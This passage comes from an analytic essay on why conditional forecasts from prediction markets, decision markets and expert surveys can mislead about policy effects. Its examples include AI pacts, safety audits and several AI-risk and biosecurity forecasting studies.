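The theories still disagree if the government's choice is evidence about its rival's choice even after the government has allowed for everything it knows, including its own motives. Philosophers use the example of psychological twins in separate rooms, each of whom knows that the other thinks the same way. With the risks in the original table, an evidentialist government would slow down if its rival were more than about 14 percentage points more likely to slow down given that it slowed down than given that it raced. So strong a connection seems unlikely between Washington and Beijing, whose leaders have different advisers, intelligence and domestic pressures. It might be more plausible if both governments relied on copies of the same AI model for advice.

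Governments should therefore use causal probabilities in nearly all of these cases and count a rival's response where there is one. (dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that prices in conditional markets follow the evidential probabilities instead.)

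## What prices in conditional markets measure

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting betting markets choose policies, an idea he soon named futarchy. Voters and politicians would still decide what they want, for example by agreeing on a measure of national welfare. Traders would then bet on how high the measure will be if the government adopts a policy and, in a second market, on how high it will be if the government doesn't. The government would adopt the policy if the price in the first market is higher. Both markets are conditional, so all trades in the market whose condition isn't met are cancelled and refunded.

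People who know something useful have a reason to trade on it, so the prices can combine knowledge from thousands of people. But a bet counts only if the government makes the matching choice, so the prices are conditional forecasts and can include selection bias.

### A board that knows more than the traders

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. His usual example is a company that may dismiss its chief executive. In *Decision Selection Bias* he plots the company's share value after a dismissal against its value if the chief executive stays. Traders know only that the true pair of values lies inside an oval on this graph, while the board decides according to the exact point. In the oval he chose, dismissal is better on average, but the price conditional on the chief executive staying is higher than the price conditional on dismissal.

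The same reversal occurs with these invented numbers:

| The chief executive is | Chance | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept | The board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | $110 | $100 | Dismisses |
| Strong | 20% | $90 | $120 | Keeps |

Averaged over weak and strong chief executives, the shares are worth $106 after a dismissal and $104 otherwise. But traders know that the board dismisses only weak chief executives, so they pay $110 in the market conditional on dismissal and $120 in the market conditional on keeping the chief executive. The board makes the right choice either way, but shareholders who see the two prices and lack the board's knowledge could campaign to keep the chief executive. They would be wrong four times out of five.

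Hanson designed his oval as a worst case. He drew many others and concluded that the problem is rare. His conclusion may be too optimistic, because a collection of ovals can't show how often real governments act on information that traders lack. A gap between prices can also have the right sign but be far too large. For the pact, the gap was 21.6 points, while the average effect was 6.5 points.

In Hanson's account, conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision makers use information that the prices don't contain. He therefore recommends letting them trade or having them publish what they know. He also recommends that they announce when they will decide and use prices from a short period just before then. A company board could probably do all this, but officials who have seen classified tests of an AI model would find it harder, since trading or publishing would reveal the results.

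### The coin market

In June 2025 dynomight described a betting market on two coins in which traders should pay more for the worse coin. Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, then set up the market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Twenty-four hours before the market closes, everyone learns which kind B is. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all trades on the other. Each contract on the flipped coin pays $1 if it lands heads.

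Anyone who had to choose a coin before the reveal should choose A. But traders soon pushed the price of coin B up to about $0.90, according to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

They did so because of the refund. Suppose a trader pays p for a contract on coin B, and let q be the chance that the trade is cancelled if B turns out to be all tails. If B is all heads, the organiser flips it and the trader gains 1 − p. If B is all tails, the trader loses p only when the trade goes ahead. The expected gain is

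0.59 × (1 − p) − 0.41 × (1 − q) × p

Setting this to zero gives the break-even price:

p = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q)

With no chance of cancellation, the price is the correct $0.59. With certain cancellation it is $1, because the trader can't lose. A price of $0.90 implies that q is about 84%. Coin B's price exceeds coin A's once q passes about 4%, so even a small chance of a well-timed refund makes the market rank the coins in the wrong order.

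dynomight concluded that futarchy doesn't work in general, and that anyone who says it does should state the extra assumptions that rule such cases out. But this was one market, run with play money, and many of the traders had probably read the argument it was meant to test. The newsletter also called the set-up artificial. People rarely know exact odds, a decisive fact rarely comes out on schedule just before a decision, and a government need not obey a single market. It compared the example to gerrymandering, which can distort an election without proving that elections are useless. The first of these complaints seems weak, because a trader who is unsure of the odds still benefits from the refund. The others are about how often such cases arise, which one experiment can't settle.

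Manifold's users later tested futarchy in a match of rock-paper-scissors. A player called Tumbles committed to a move each round, and the users played whichever move their conditional markets favoured, winning 4–3. Someone choosing at random would win a best-of-seven match half the time, so the result is weak evidence for futarchy, and the newsletter didn't consider it a meaningful test either.

### Putting the market in charge

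By the close of the coin market, the prices are no longer misleading. If coin B always lands heads, its price rises to about $1 and the organiser flips it. If it always lands tails, its price falls sharply and the organiser flips A. Following the closing prices gives heads 83.6% of the time on average, more often than flipping either coin alone.

Hanson argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. The remedy is to leave no time between the price and the decision for new information to arrive.

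dynomight had already described a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes at once, on a 2 everyone learns what kind of coin B is, and on any other number nothing happens. The closing and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so q is one half and coin B trades at about $0.74. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, although A is more likely to land heads.

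The coin chosen by mistake is only one percentage point worse, but the gap could be larger. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being all heads, it would still trade at about $0.62, above coin A's price. The organiser would sometimes choose it even though it was 15 points worse.

Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both versions. For the second, he proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with the options to flip A, flip B or wait, so that no information can arrive between the price and the choice. This should work where somebody controls the timetable, but a government doesn't control it if it might have to decide on an AI pact the morning after a serious incident.

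The new information can also come from the traders. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested using markets to predict whether he would reinstate banned commenters who appealed. In dynomight's hypothetical version, Alexander reads only the appeals priced above 25%. Suppose an appeal trades at 30% and one trader thinks the true chance is 20%. If the trader is right, others will probably reach the same view, the price will fall below 25% and the bet will be void, but if the trader is wrong, the bet will probably stand. Pessimists therefore have little reason to trade, and the price stays too high.

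Some critics go further and argue that traders' beliefs about what a decision would indicate can become a confounder. In an invented example, an emergency system for shutting down data centres lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 45% in dangerous worlds and from 10% to 5% in safe ones. The two kinds of world are equally common, and a market decides whether to build the system. Traders assume the market will approve it mainly when some of them have private evidence of danger, so they think 80% of the worlds where the system is approved are dangerous, compared with 20% of those where it is rejected.

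With the system: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5% = 37%

Without it: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

When the market rejects a system, the rejection cancels every bet on what would have happened if the system had been approved. Traders who held a mistaken belief about the results of approval lose nothing, and those who disagreed can't profit from being right, so the belief could survive indefinitely.

Hanson would answer that approval can't reveal anything if the final prices already reflect everything the traders know. That seems right at the last moment of a market if the traders have finished learning from one another. But futarchy is most useful when knowledge is scattered, and then each trader has reason to think the outcome will reveal something.

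Traders can also distort prices deliberately. Some cryptocurrency projects already use futarchy, in which a project's token has one price if a proposal passes and another if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how a proposer can push the first price above the second without adding as much value for token holders. It concludes that such markets can't yet run safely without human reviewers.

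### Betting on the price just before the decision

In January 2026 Alexander proposed a different remedy in *Mantic Monday*. An organiser would open the usual pair of conditional markets, then a second pair in which people bet on what prices in the first pair will be the day before the decision. By then, most events that could affect both the decision and the outcome will either have happened or not.

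His example is an American election. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil, which would add 5 percentage points to economic growth under either party and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Without oil, the economy would grow 5% under the Democrats and 2% under the Republicans. Growth would therefore be 3 points higher under the Democrats with or without oil.

| | Democrats win | Republicans win | Difference |
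|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional markets | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.4 points |
| Markets on the eve-of-election prices | 6.25% | 3.25% | 3 points |

The ordinary markets understate the difference because a Republican victory is evidence of oil. On the eve of the election everyone knows whether there is oil, and the first pair of prices differs by 3 points either way. The second pair averages over the two cases using the original 25% chance, because these bets stand whoever wins.

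Statisticians do much the same when they adjust for a confounder. They estimate the outcome within each kind of world, then average using each kind's share of all worlds. Alexander wasn't sure that his method would still work if a policy worked better in some worlds than in others, though the answers he got from AI models indicated that it would. The first invented pact is such a case, since it lowers risk by 10 percentage points in alarmed worlds and 5 in indifferent ones. If traders can tell just before the decision which kind of world they are in, the second markets give the interventional probabilities, which are 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 35% = 27.5% with the pact and 34% without it.

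If traders still can't tell, the eve-of-decision prices remain 14.7% and 36.3%, and the second markets predict those prices. Alexander acknowledges this limit. For example, each voter might know that their finances are improving before anyone has compiled the statistics. Governments considering an AI pact would often know things that traders don't.

The method also needs accurate prices for the unlikely option. If oil makes a Republican victory 90% likely, bets on the economy under the Democrats will probably be void, so few people will bother to correct a wrong price.

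Another Manifold user had tried adding derivative markets to the coin experiment, and the main prices stayed far apart. This isn't strong evidence against Alexander's proposal, because he takes the answer from the derivative markets and doesn't expect them to correct the main ones. Hanson added a link to the proposal in his own post that month without saying whether he agreed.

### Deciding at random

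The most reliable remedy is to make some of the decisions at random. dynomight suggests announcing that a 20-sided die will be rolled. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker does whatever seems best, including following the market if they wish. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. As in any randomised trial, this removes the selection bias. Hanson described a similar scheme in 2006, with a coin toss whenever two dice both came up one.

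Cancelling the other bets is essential. The table below shows several rules applied to the invented pact, whose average effect over all worlds was a 6.5-point reduction.

| When the bets count | Risk with the pact | Risk without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, and no decision is random | 14.7% | 36.3% | 21.6 points |
| Always, and a coin toss makes 5% of decisions | 16.3% | 36.2% | 19.9 points |
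| Only when a coin toss decides | 27.5% | 34.0% | 6.5 points |

Choosing the strategy by coin toss in 5% of cases hardly changes the prices if trades also settle in the other 95%. The selection bias disappears if trades settle only in the randomly decided cases, however rare those are.

Deciding by coin toss sometimes imposes a policy that nobody wanted. Hanson thinks that dropping a wanted policy at random does much less harm, so he suggests that a futarchy reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. A commenter on his post asked whether the market wouldn't also have to be conditional on the decision being random.

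The pact example suggests that the reader was right. Governments would adopt the pact in 740 of the 4,000 worlds, and a lottery would block it in 37 of those. If the "no pact" market settles in every world without a pact, the 37 blocked worlds are mixed with 3,260 others, and the price moves only from 36.3% to 36.2%. If it settles only in the blocked worlds, the price is 23.8%. This is the risk the adopting worlds would face without the pact, which ordinary conditional forecasts don't provide. Comparing it with the 14.7% risk with the pact gives the pact's effect in those worlds.

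In the last minutes of trading, Hanson's version might work without the extra condition. If the market is clearly about to accept a proposal, only the lottery can reject it, so a bet on rejection is already a bet on a random rejection.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory) argues that random decisions can be much rarer than 5%. In the proposed scheme, the organiser cancels the market 99.9% of the time and chooses at random the other 0.1%. A trader won't spend an hour on a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $10,000, so the organiser offers $10 million and gets it back if the market is cancelled. The expected cost is still $10,000, and the post estimates that an insurer would take on the risk for about $10,010.

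Commenters doubted that such markets would be cheap, because traders have to set aside money for bets that almost never count, when they could earn perhaps 5% a year on government debt. One suggested solution is to run a thousand markets at once, announce that one chosen at random will count, and let traders use the same money in all of them.

Another commenter worried about manipulation. Suppose distorting an ordinary market would cost a company $1 million in losing bets. If the bets count only one time in a thousand, the expected cost is $1,000, which is very little to pay for a favourable government decision. The original poster replied that bets would also be a thousand times larger, so the expected cost would still be $1 million. This reply holds only if honest traders can find the much larger stakes needed to bet against the company.

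The post also claims that real decisions are already random enough for conditional prices to reflect part of a policy's effect. But a president may ignore the markets because of a temperament that also affects other policies. Unlike a coin toss, such a decision reveals something about the world even though it is unpredictable.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Selection bias arises even when forecasters are honest. A different problem is that they may lie to influence which policy is chosen.

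Suppose an AI company is choosing between two repairs for a faulty model and will use whichever has the higher forecast chance of success. The first works 50% of the time and the second 25%. If a forecaster reports these chances truthfully, the company chooses the first repair and the forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the company chooses the second, and the average penalty falls to about 0.19. The false forecast for the first repair is never scored because nobody tries that repair. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses these probabilities in an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm.

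In 2010 Othman and Sandholm studied decision makers who always take the option with the highest forecast. They constructed a scoring rule that gives a single expert good incentives, which the common symmetric rules fail to do. They also proved that in a market with many traders, someone can always gain by exaggerating.

The way out is to give every option some chance of being chosen, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, propose. The decision maker can still choose the best-looking option nearly every time. If an option has probability φ of being chosen, the forecaster's score for it is divided by φ. The forecaster receives that score only a fraction φ of the time, so the two cancel:

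φ × (score / φ) = score

The expected score for each option then depends only on the forecast's accuracy. In the repair example, reporting 20% instead of 50% now adds 0.09 to the expected penalty, even if the company would try the first repair only one time in fifty. If an option had no chance of being chosen, no reward could encourage an accurate forecast, because nobody would ever find out whether the forecast was right.

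In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) turn this into tradable contracts. A contract on an option with a 2% chance of being chosen pays $50 if the company chooses that option and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. If the option would succeed 30% of the time, the contract is worth 0.02 × 0.3 × $50 = $0.30, so its price in dollars still equals the probability of success. But an organiser who sells 10,000 of these contracts for $3,000 could owe $500,000. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) warn that very small probabilities of being chosen lead to erratic rewards and large worst-case losses.

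Larger payoffs for rare choices can also remove selection bias. In the pact example, alarmed governments adopt the pact half the time and indifferent ones 5% of the time. If bets on the pact pay double in alarmed worlds and twenty times as much in indifferent ones, the 140 indifferent worlds with a pact count as much as all 2,800 indifferent worlds. The price is then 27.5%, the interventional probability. This requires someone to know each government's chance of adopting the pact, which is realistic only when the decision maker has set that chance.

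Another approach is to reward the forecaster for the result instead of the accuracy of the forecast. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied this in 2020, and Boeken and colleagues describe their "utility score". If the AI company pays the forecaster more when the repair works, the forecaster has no reason to steer the company towards the worse option. The forecaster also has no reason to report exact probabilities, because saying 90% and 10% leads to the same choice as 50% and 25%. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small bonus for accuracy fixes this for the chosen option. The company must know that the options differ in value by at least some minimum, and keep the bonus small enough that the forecaster never earns more by recommending the worse one.

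Wang and Pfeiffer avoid random decisions by asking forecasters to predict something that doesn't depend on the decision. A regulator could run a confidential test of each repair, ask experts to forecast the results, and pay them for accuracy. The forecasts would combine what the experts know, and the regulator could always choose the repair that looked best. In computer simulations, agents trained this way performed about as well as an ideal statistical model with access to everyone's information. The approach requires the test to be a good indicator of whether the repair will work.

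### Forecasts that change the decision

A forecast can affect the outcome it is about. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a prediction that COVID-19 cases will rise. If it leads the government to order social distancing, cases may fall, making the prediction wrong. If a forecast of few cases leads the government to do nothing, cases will rise and that forecast will be wrong too. In a simple version of the example where both always happen, no correct forecast exists.

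Conditional forecasts can solve this problem. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be correct whatever the government does in response. This holds if the forecast affects cases only through the government's choice and no confounder affects both that choice and the number of cases. A forecast about an AI pact would often fail the second condition.

Even when both conditions hold, ordinary scoring can reward false forecasts. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on one road and easy on another. A forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam on the first road, so that all the drivers take the second, and earn a good score there. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees correct forecasts for every way forecasts might influence decisions. Their theorem applies even if every option always has some chance of being chosen, because ordinary scores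 don't adjust for those chances.

Their solution is to remove the advantage of easy questions. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says f, the average Brier penalty is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, which a forecaster can change by changing the decision. In the repair example, it is 0.25 for the first repair and about 0.19 for the second, which is why lying improved the forecaster's score. If the organiser estimates the second term from past outcomes and subtracts it, only the error remains. The estimate needs at least two outcomes for each option tried, so it could work for weekly traffic forecasts or repeated safety tests, but not for a single treaty.

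### What AI policy could leave to chance

Safety audits would be easy to randomise. Suppose a regulator oversees 40 AI developers and can audit ten of them each year. It could give each of the ten developers with the worst records a 50% chance of an audit and each of the other thirty a one-in-six chance. Forecasters could predict how many serious incidents each developer will have with and without an audit. Bets on audited developers would pay twice the normal amount in the first group and six times the normal amount in the second. The regulator would still carry out half of its audits at the ten developers with the worst records.

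Choosing developers for audit by lottery would measure the effect of being audited, which may be smaller than the effect of having an audit programme. Developers who are not chosen may still behave more carefully because they could be chosen next year.

A regulator could also randomise when a new rule takes effect. Half of the companies might have to start reporting dangerous test results in January and the other half in July. The difference between the two groups in the first six months would show the effect of early reporting, provided the second group doesn't voluntarily start before July. Catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison, so it would have to use incidents, which happen often enough.

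A treaty between the United States and China would be hard to randomize, because there would be only one and neither government could trust the other to obey a coin flip. A government that signed because of a lottery might enforce the treaty badly or soon leave, so the market would be pricing a worse treaty than one that both sides wanted. The scheme in *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* has the same limit because, as one commenter pointed out, it works only for decision makers who agree to take part.

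Randomly rejecting a treaty that both governments want would be easier to arrange, but hard to justify. With the invented numbers for the pact, a 5% chance of rejection would add about 0.45 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in worlds where the governments were about to adopt it. Even dynomight, who favours randomisation, hopes NATO never randomises a decision about a no-fly zone. It would also be hard to attract honest bets to a market on total catastrophe, because nobody could collect the winnings.

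Some treaty decisions might be nearly random without anyone planning it. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the vote is nearly tied. Similarly, bets on an AI treaty could count only if the US Senate ratified or rejected it by one or two votes. The prices would then reflect cases where the vote was close, which are the ones that matter to an advocate. But dynomight notes that a narrow result can affect what follows. A treaty that barely passed might be easier for the next president to abandon.

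Governments that had signed a treaty could still randomise parts of it, such as which data centres the inspectors visit each month.

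## Conditional probabilities from AI workshops and surveys

Most conditional forecasts about AI come from workshops and surveys, where nobody bets money or randomises whether the condition is met. The organisers choose the conditions, a fairly small group estimates the probabilities, and readers decide whether to treat the difference between two probabilities as the effect of a policy.

### The 2023 workshop

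In spring 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 professional forecasters and specialists for two days. The institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause in AI development. Programs such as Auto-GPT had recently begun to let a language model pursue a goal by calling itself repeatedly through its API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. Such an agent might keep improving itself by rewriting its "wrapper", the code around the model.

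In *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), participants gave this kind of self-improvement a 90% chance without restrictions on API access and a 67% chance with them. They thought such restrictions were only 7% likely by 2027. Aldred concluded that for anyone worried about self-improving agents, raising the chance of restrictions was "potentially a high impact intervention". An average of five or six people answered each question, and Aldred warned against treating the medians as authoritative.

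The conclusion depends on the baseline risk in adopting worlds, which the workshop didn't estimate. If self-improvement would have been 90% likely there without restrictions, the restrictions remove the whole 23 points. If it would have been 67% likely anyway, perhaps because companies in those worlds already guard their models closely, the whole gap is selection and the restrictions do nothing. The baseline could also be above 90%, in which case the gap understates the benefit. (With no further assumptions, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.)

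The workshop's other numbers suggest one way in which adopting worlds differ. Participants saw a 5% chance that the United States would adopt both API restrictions and export controls on language models, which would make it illegal to open-source a model above a certain power. They put self-improvement at 60% with both policies and 90% with one or neither. So about five in seven of the worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. If the medians are consistent with one another, the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone is

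(7% × 67% − 5% × 60%) / 2% = 84.5%

Medians from such small groups may not fit together this neatly. If they do, the estimate for worlds with only API restrictions is just about 5 points below the 90%, so a campaign that won only those restrictions should not expect a 23-point reduction.

### Warning shots and the 23-point gap

Participants also put the chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% if not. They reasoned that a warning shot could win support for policies that had seemed too extreme. Worlds with compute limits would then be more likely than worlds without them to have had a catastrophe, as in confounding by indication. The participants did not give a similar pair of estimates for API restrictions, but Aldred describes the effect of warning shots on policy as a recurring theme of the workshop.

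How much of the 23-point gap could this explain? Suppose, as an invented case, that a moderate catastrophe happens in 30% of worlds and triples the chance of API restrictions, just as it tripled the forecast for compute limits. Then 56% of adopting worlds have had a catastrophe, compared with 28% of the others. Suppose also that a catastrophe frightens companies into holding their agents back. To keep the forecast for non-adopting worlds at 90%, the chance of self-improvement after a catastrophe can't be below about 64%, even if it is certain everywhere else. The baseline risk in adopting worlds would then be

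0.56 × 64% + 0.44 × 100% = 80%

In that case, selection accounts for 10 of the 23 points and the restrictions for 13. But a catastrophe might instead be a sign that agents are already improving themselves. The baseline could then be as high as 94%, and the restrictions would remove 27 points. Under these assumptions, warning shots alone can't explain the whole gap, though they could combine with other differences, such as the export controls.

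Aldred defines a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or a series of them within 30 days, that leads a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern. Worlds that meet this condition therefore have a worried official as well as a disaster, and worried officials are more likely to restrict AI whatever the size of the disaster. The definition may also partly explain why participants thought a moderate catastrophe by 2030 was 80% likely, but a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity only 2% likely.

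### How the workshop's forecasts turned out

Several of the deadlines have passed, and some other forecasts have come true early.

| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Meta released a comparable open-weight model, Llama 3.1, in July 2024 |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | President Biden ordered it in October 2023; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
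| US limits on training compute by 2025 | 10% or 30% | No limits |
| A US president publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | Neither Biden nor Trump did |
| Sam Altman publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | About 25% | Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, after the deadline |
| Both candidates discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | AI barely came up |

At least one policy, the reporting requirement, came within six months of the workshop without an AI disaster to prompt it. The absence of compute limits by 2025 is compatible with both the 10% and the 30% probabilities.

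API restrictions were not in place by early December 2026 either, so the 67% forecast will probably never be tested. The 90% forecast looks reasonable in hindsight, since Claude models now write most of Anthropic's code, plausibly including the wrappers around them. But even if the 90% was correct, it is not evidence of what effect restrictions would have had.

### Informative events and useful levers

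A forecaster can also use conditional probabilities to decide which events are worth watching. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

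Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change depending on whether the event happened. From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. The highest score, 6.34% of the maximum possible, was for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Another high score, 3.55%, was for a question about events such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. A question about compute restrictions, taken from an existing forecasting platform, scored only 0.13%.

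McCaslin and colleagues used the scores to find good questions, not to rank policies. A reader who took the scores as a policy ranking would conclude that compute restrictions hardly matter. An event can be evidence about an outcome without causing it. If AI systems began freezing people's bank accounts, that would be evidence that their developers had lost control of them. A law that unfroze the accounts within a week would keep the event from meeting the definition without restoring the developers' control.

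A policy can also reduce risk and still have zero value of information. In one version of the earlier example with high-hazard and low-hazard worlds, the policy cut risk in both kinds of world, but the forecast was 20.9% with or without it. Hearing that governments had adopted the policy would therefore not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk.

A policy also scores low if nobody expects governments to adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy halves the risk from 20% to 10% and that adoption depends only on luck. If adoption is 50% likely, learning whether the policy was adopted changes the forecast by an average of 5 percentage points. If adoption is 2% likely, the average change is about 0.4 points, although the policy works just as well. An advocate might prefer the unlikely policy if a small campaign could greatly raise its chances.

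### Safeguards against engineered epidemics

In 2025 the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
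|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are better evidence about a policy than the workshop's 90% and 67%. Respondents first had to assume that AI had given non-experts this ability, then say how the risk would change with the safeguards in place. This order holds fixed the danger most likely to prompt the safeguards. The institute treated the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% as an effect of the safeguards, saying that such measures could substantially reduce the risk. That reading seems mostly fair.

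Some selection could remain. A government that requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA may also run better laboratories and catch outbreaks sooner, or it may have introduced screening after someone nearly released a virus. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the 0.4% as conditional on the "adoption" of the measures, which would let forecasters infer either. The 0.4% is also a forecast for the measures together, so it can't show how much to spend on each.

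The 1.5% is harder to interpret. It was conditional on AI matching the virologists in a test held in early 2026, but most respondents didn't expect this until after 2030. They might therefore have taken such an early success as evidence that AI was progressing much faster than they had thought, and raised their forecasts partly for that reason. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

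If 1.5% was what experts would believe on learning of that result, forecasts made after it should have been much higher than 0.3%, but they don't seem to have been. The institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Their median forecast of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two groups differed and some respondents may not have heard about o3, so this is only weak evidence that the original condition had led experts to imagine a more alarming world.

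Respondents to the later survey also forecast the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecasts had been 27% and 12%, respectively. Three months after the first survey, 65 respondents answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

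Parry and colleagues also asked what risk people would estimate if a repeat of the trial with newer models found 25% success with language models and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. Arranging for the trial to fail could not reduce the risk of an epidemic, so these answers can only be about what the result would reveal, and the survey used them that way.

### Progress scenarios in the expert panel

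The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. The published conditional forecasts from its two summer 2026 waves depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030, not on any policy. In the the closest thing to a policy question, which was unconditional, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A US directive of 12 June cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but it did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

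The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) says such comparisons help to "partially identify the additional risk" from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because other factors can affect both the speed of progress and the risk. Weak regulation, for example, could make progress faster and also make AI more dangerous at any given speed. A government that slowed progress without fixing the regulation would then reduce the risk by less than the full 4 percentage points.

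The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which allows a rough check for selection. With rapid progress, their medians were 15% by 2100 for any cause and 10% for AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, AI accounted for 2%, or roughly 30% of the total, which again leaves about 5%. If experts had imagined that a major war or some other global disaster would cause the slow progress, the risk from other causes should have been higher in that scenario. So they probably weren't thinking much about such disasters. However, medians don't subtract exactly, and the check can't show whether experts assumed weak regulation of AI, because that would mainly affect the risk from AI.

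The next wave uses more openly causal language. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress "would increase" American life expectancy by almost 16 years by 2100, compared with six if progress is slow. AI might well help find new treatments, but a country that stays rich and peaceful would probably have both faster AI progress and longer lives, so the ten-year difference need not all come from AI.

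Even the scenarios' probabilities are hard to interpret, because the same answer can reflect very different beliefs about how likely a scenario is. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the original question, which was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who answers 30% for rapid progress could mean a 30% chance that every panellist will choose it, or certainty that three in ten will.

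### A survey that asked for effects

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt to keep selection out of the answers. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how six policies would change economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force. They asked directly for each policy's effect, instructing respondents to judge it in isolation and set aside the conditions, "political or otherwise", under which the country might adopt it.

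The median economist thought retraining support would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth by 2030 and 0.5 points to labour force participation. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month would leave growth unchanged and lower participation by 2 points. An AI "Manhattan Project", costing about $120 billion a year, had the largest forecast effect on growth, at 0.2 or 0.3 points depending on how fast AI progresses.

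The respondents' comments show why the instruction was needed. Some predicted that a universal basic income would become inevitable if AI progressed rapidly, and economists also expected rapid progress to push people out of the labour force. Without the instruction, a forecast of labour force participation conditional on a basic income would have combined the jobs lost to AI with the work people gave up because of the payments, and a reader could have blamed the payments for both.

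But another question in the same survey uses the usual wording. Respondents estimate how likely each AI progress scenario is "conditional on" the United States carrying out the Manhattan Project policy before 2027. A government would be more likely to spend that much if it had seen signs that rapid progress was close, so an economist could reasonably give a higher chance of rapid progress while believing that the money would achieve nothing. An economist who applied the earlier instruction to this question would answer differently.

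The ordinary conditional is the right one for some purposes. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six forecasters and five policy experts gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, and a 46% chance that, if one did, the military or intelligence agencies would control it. The workshop's organisers used these figures to argue for preparing for several possible futures. An official drafting rules for such a project would want the 46% to account for whatever crisis had led the government to start it.

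### How people read "if"

Organisers could reply that experts answer these questions causally whatever the wording. Someone who hears "if the United States restricts API access" will probably think about what agents could no longer do, without considering what sort of government would pass the restrictions. The 67% would then be close to an interventional probability, and most of the 23-point gap would be an effect of the restrictions.

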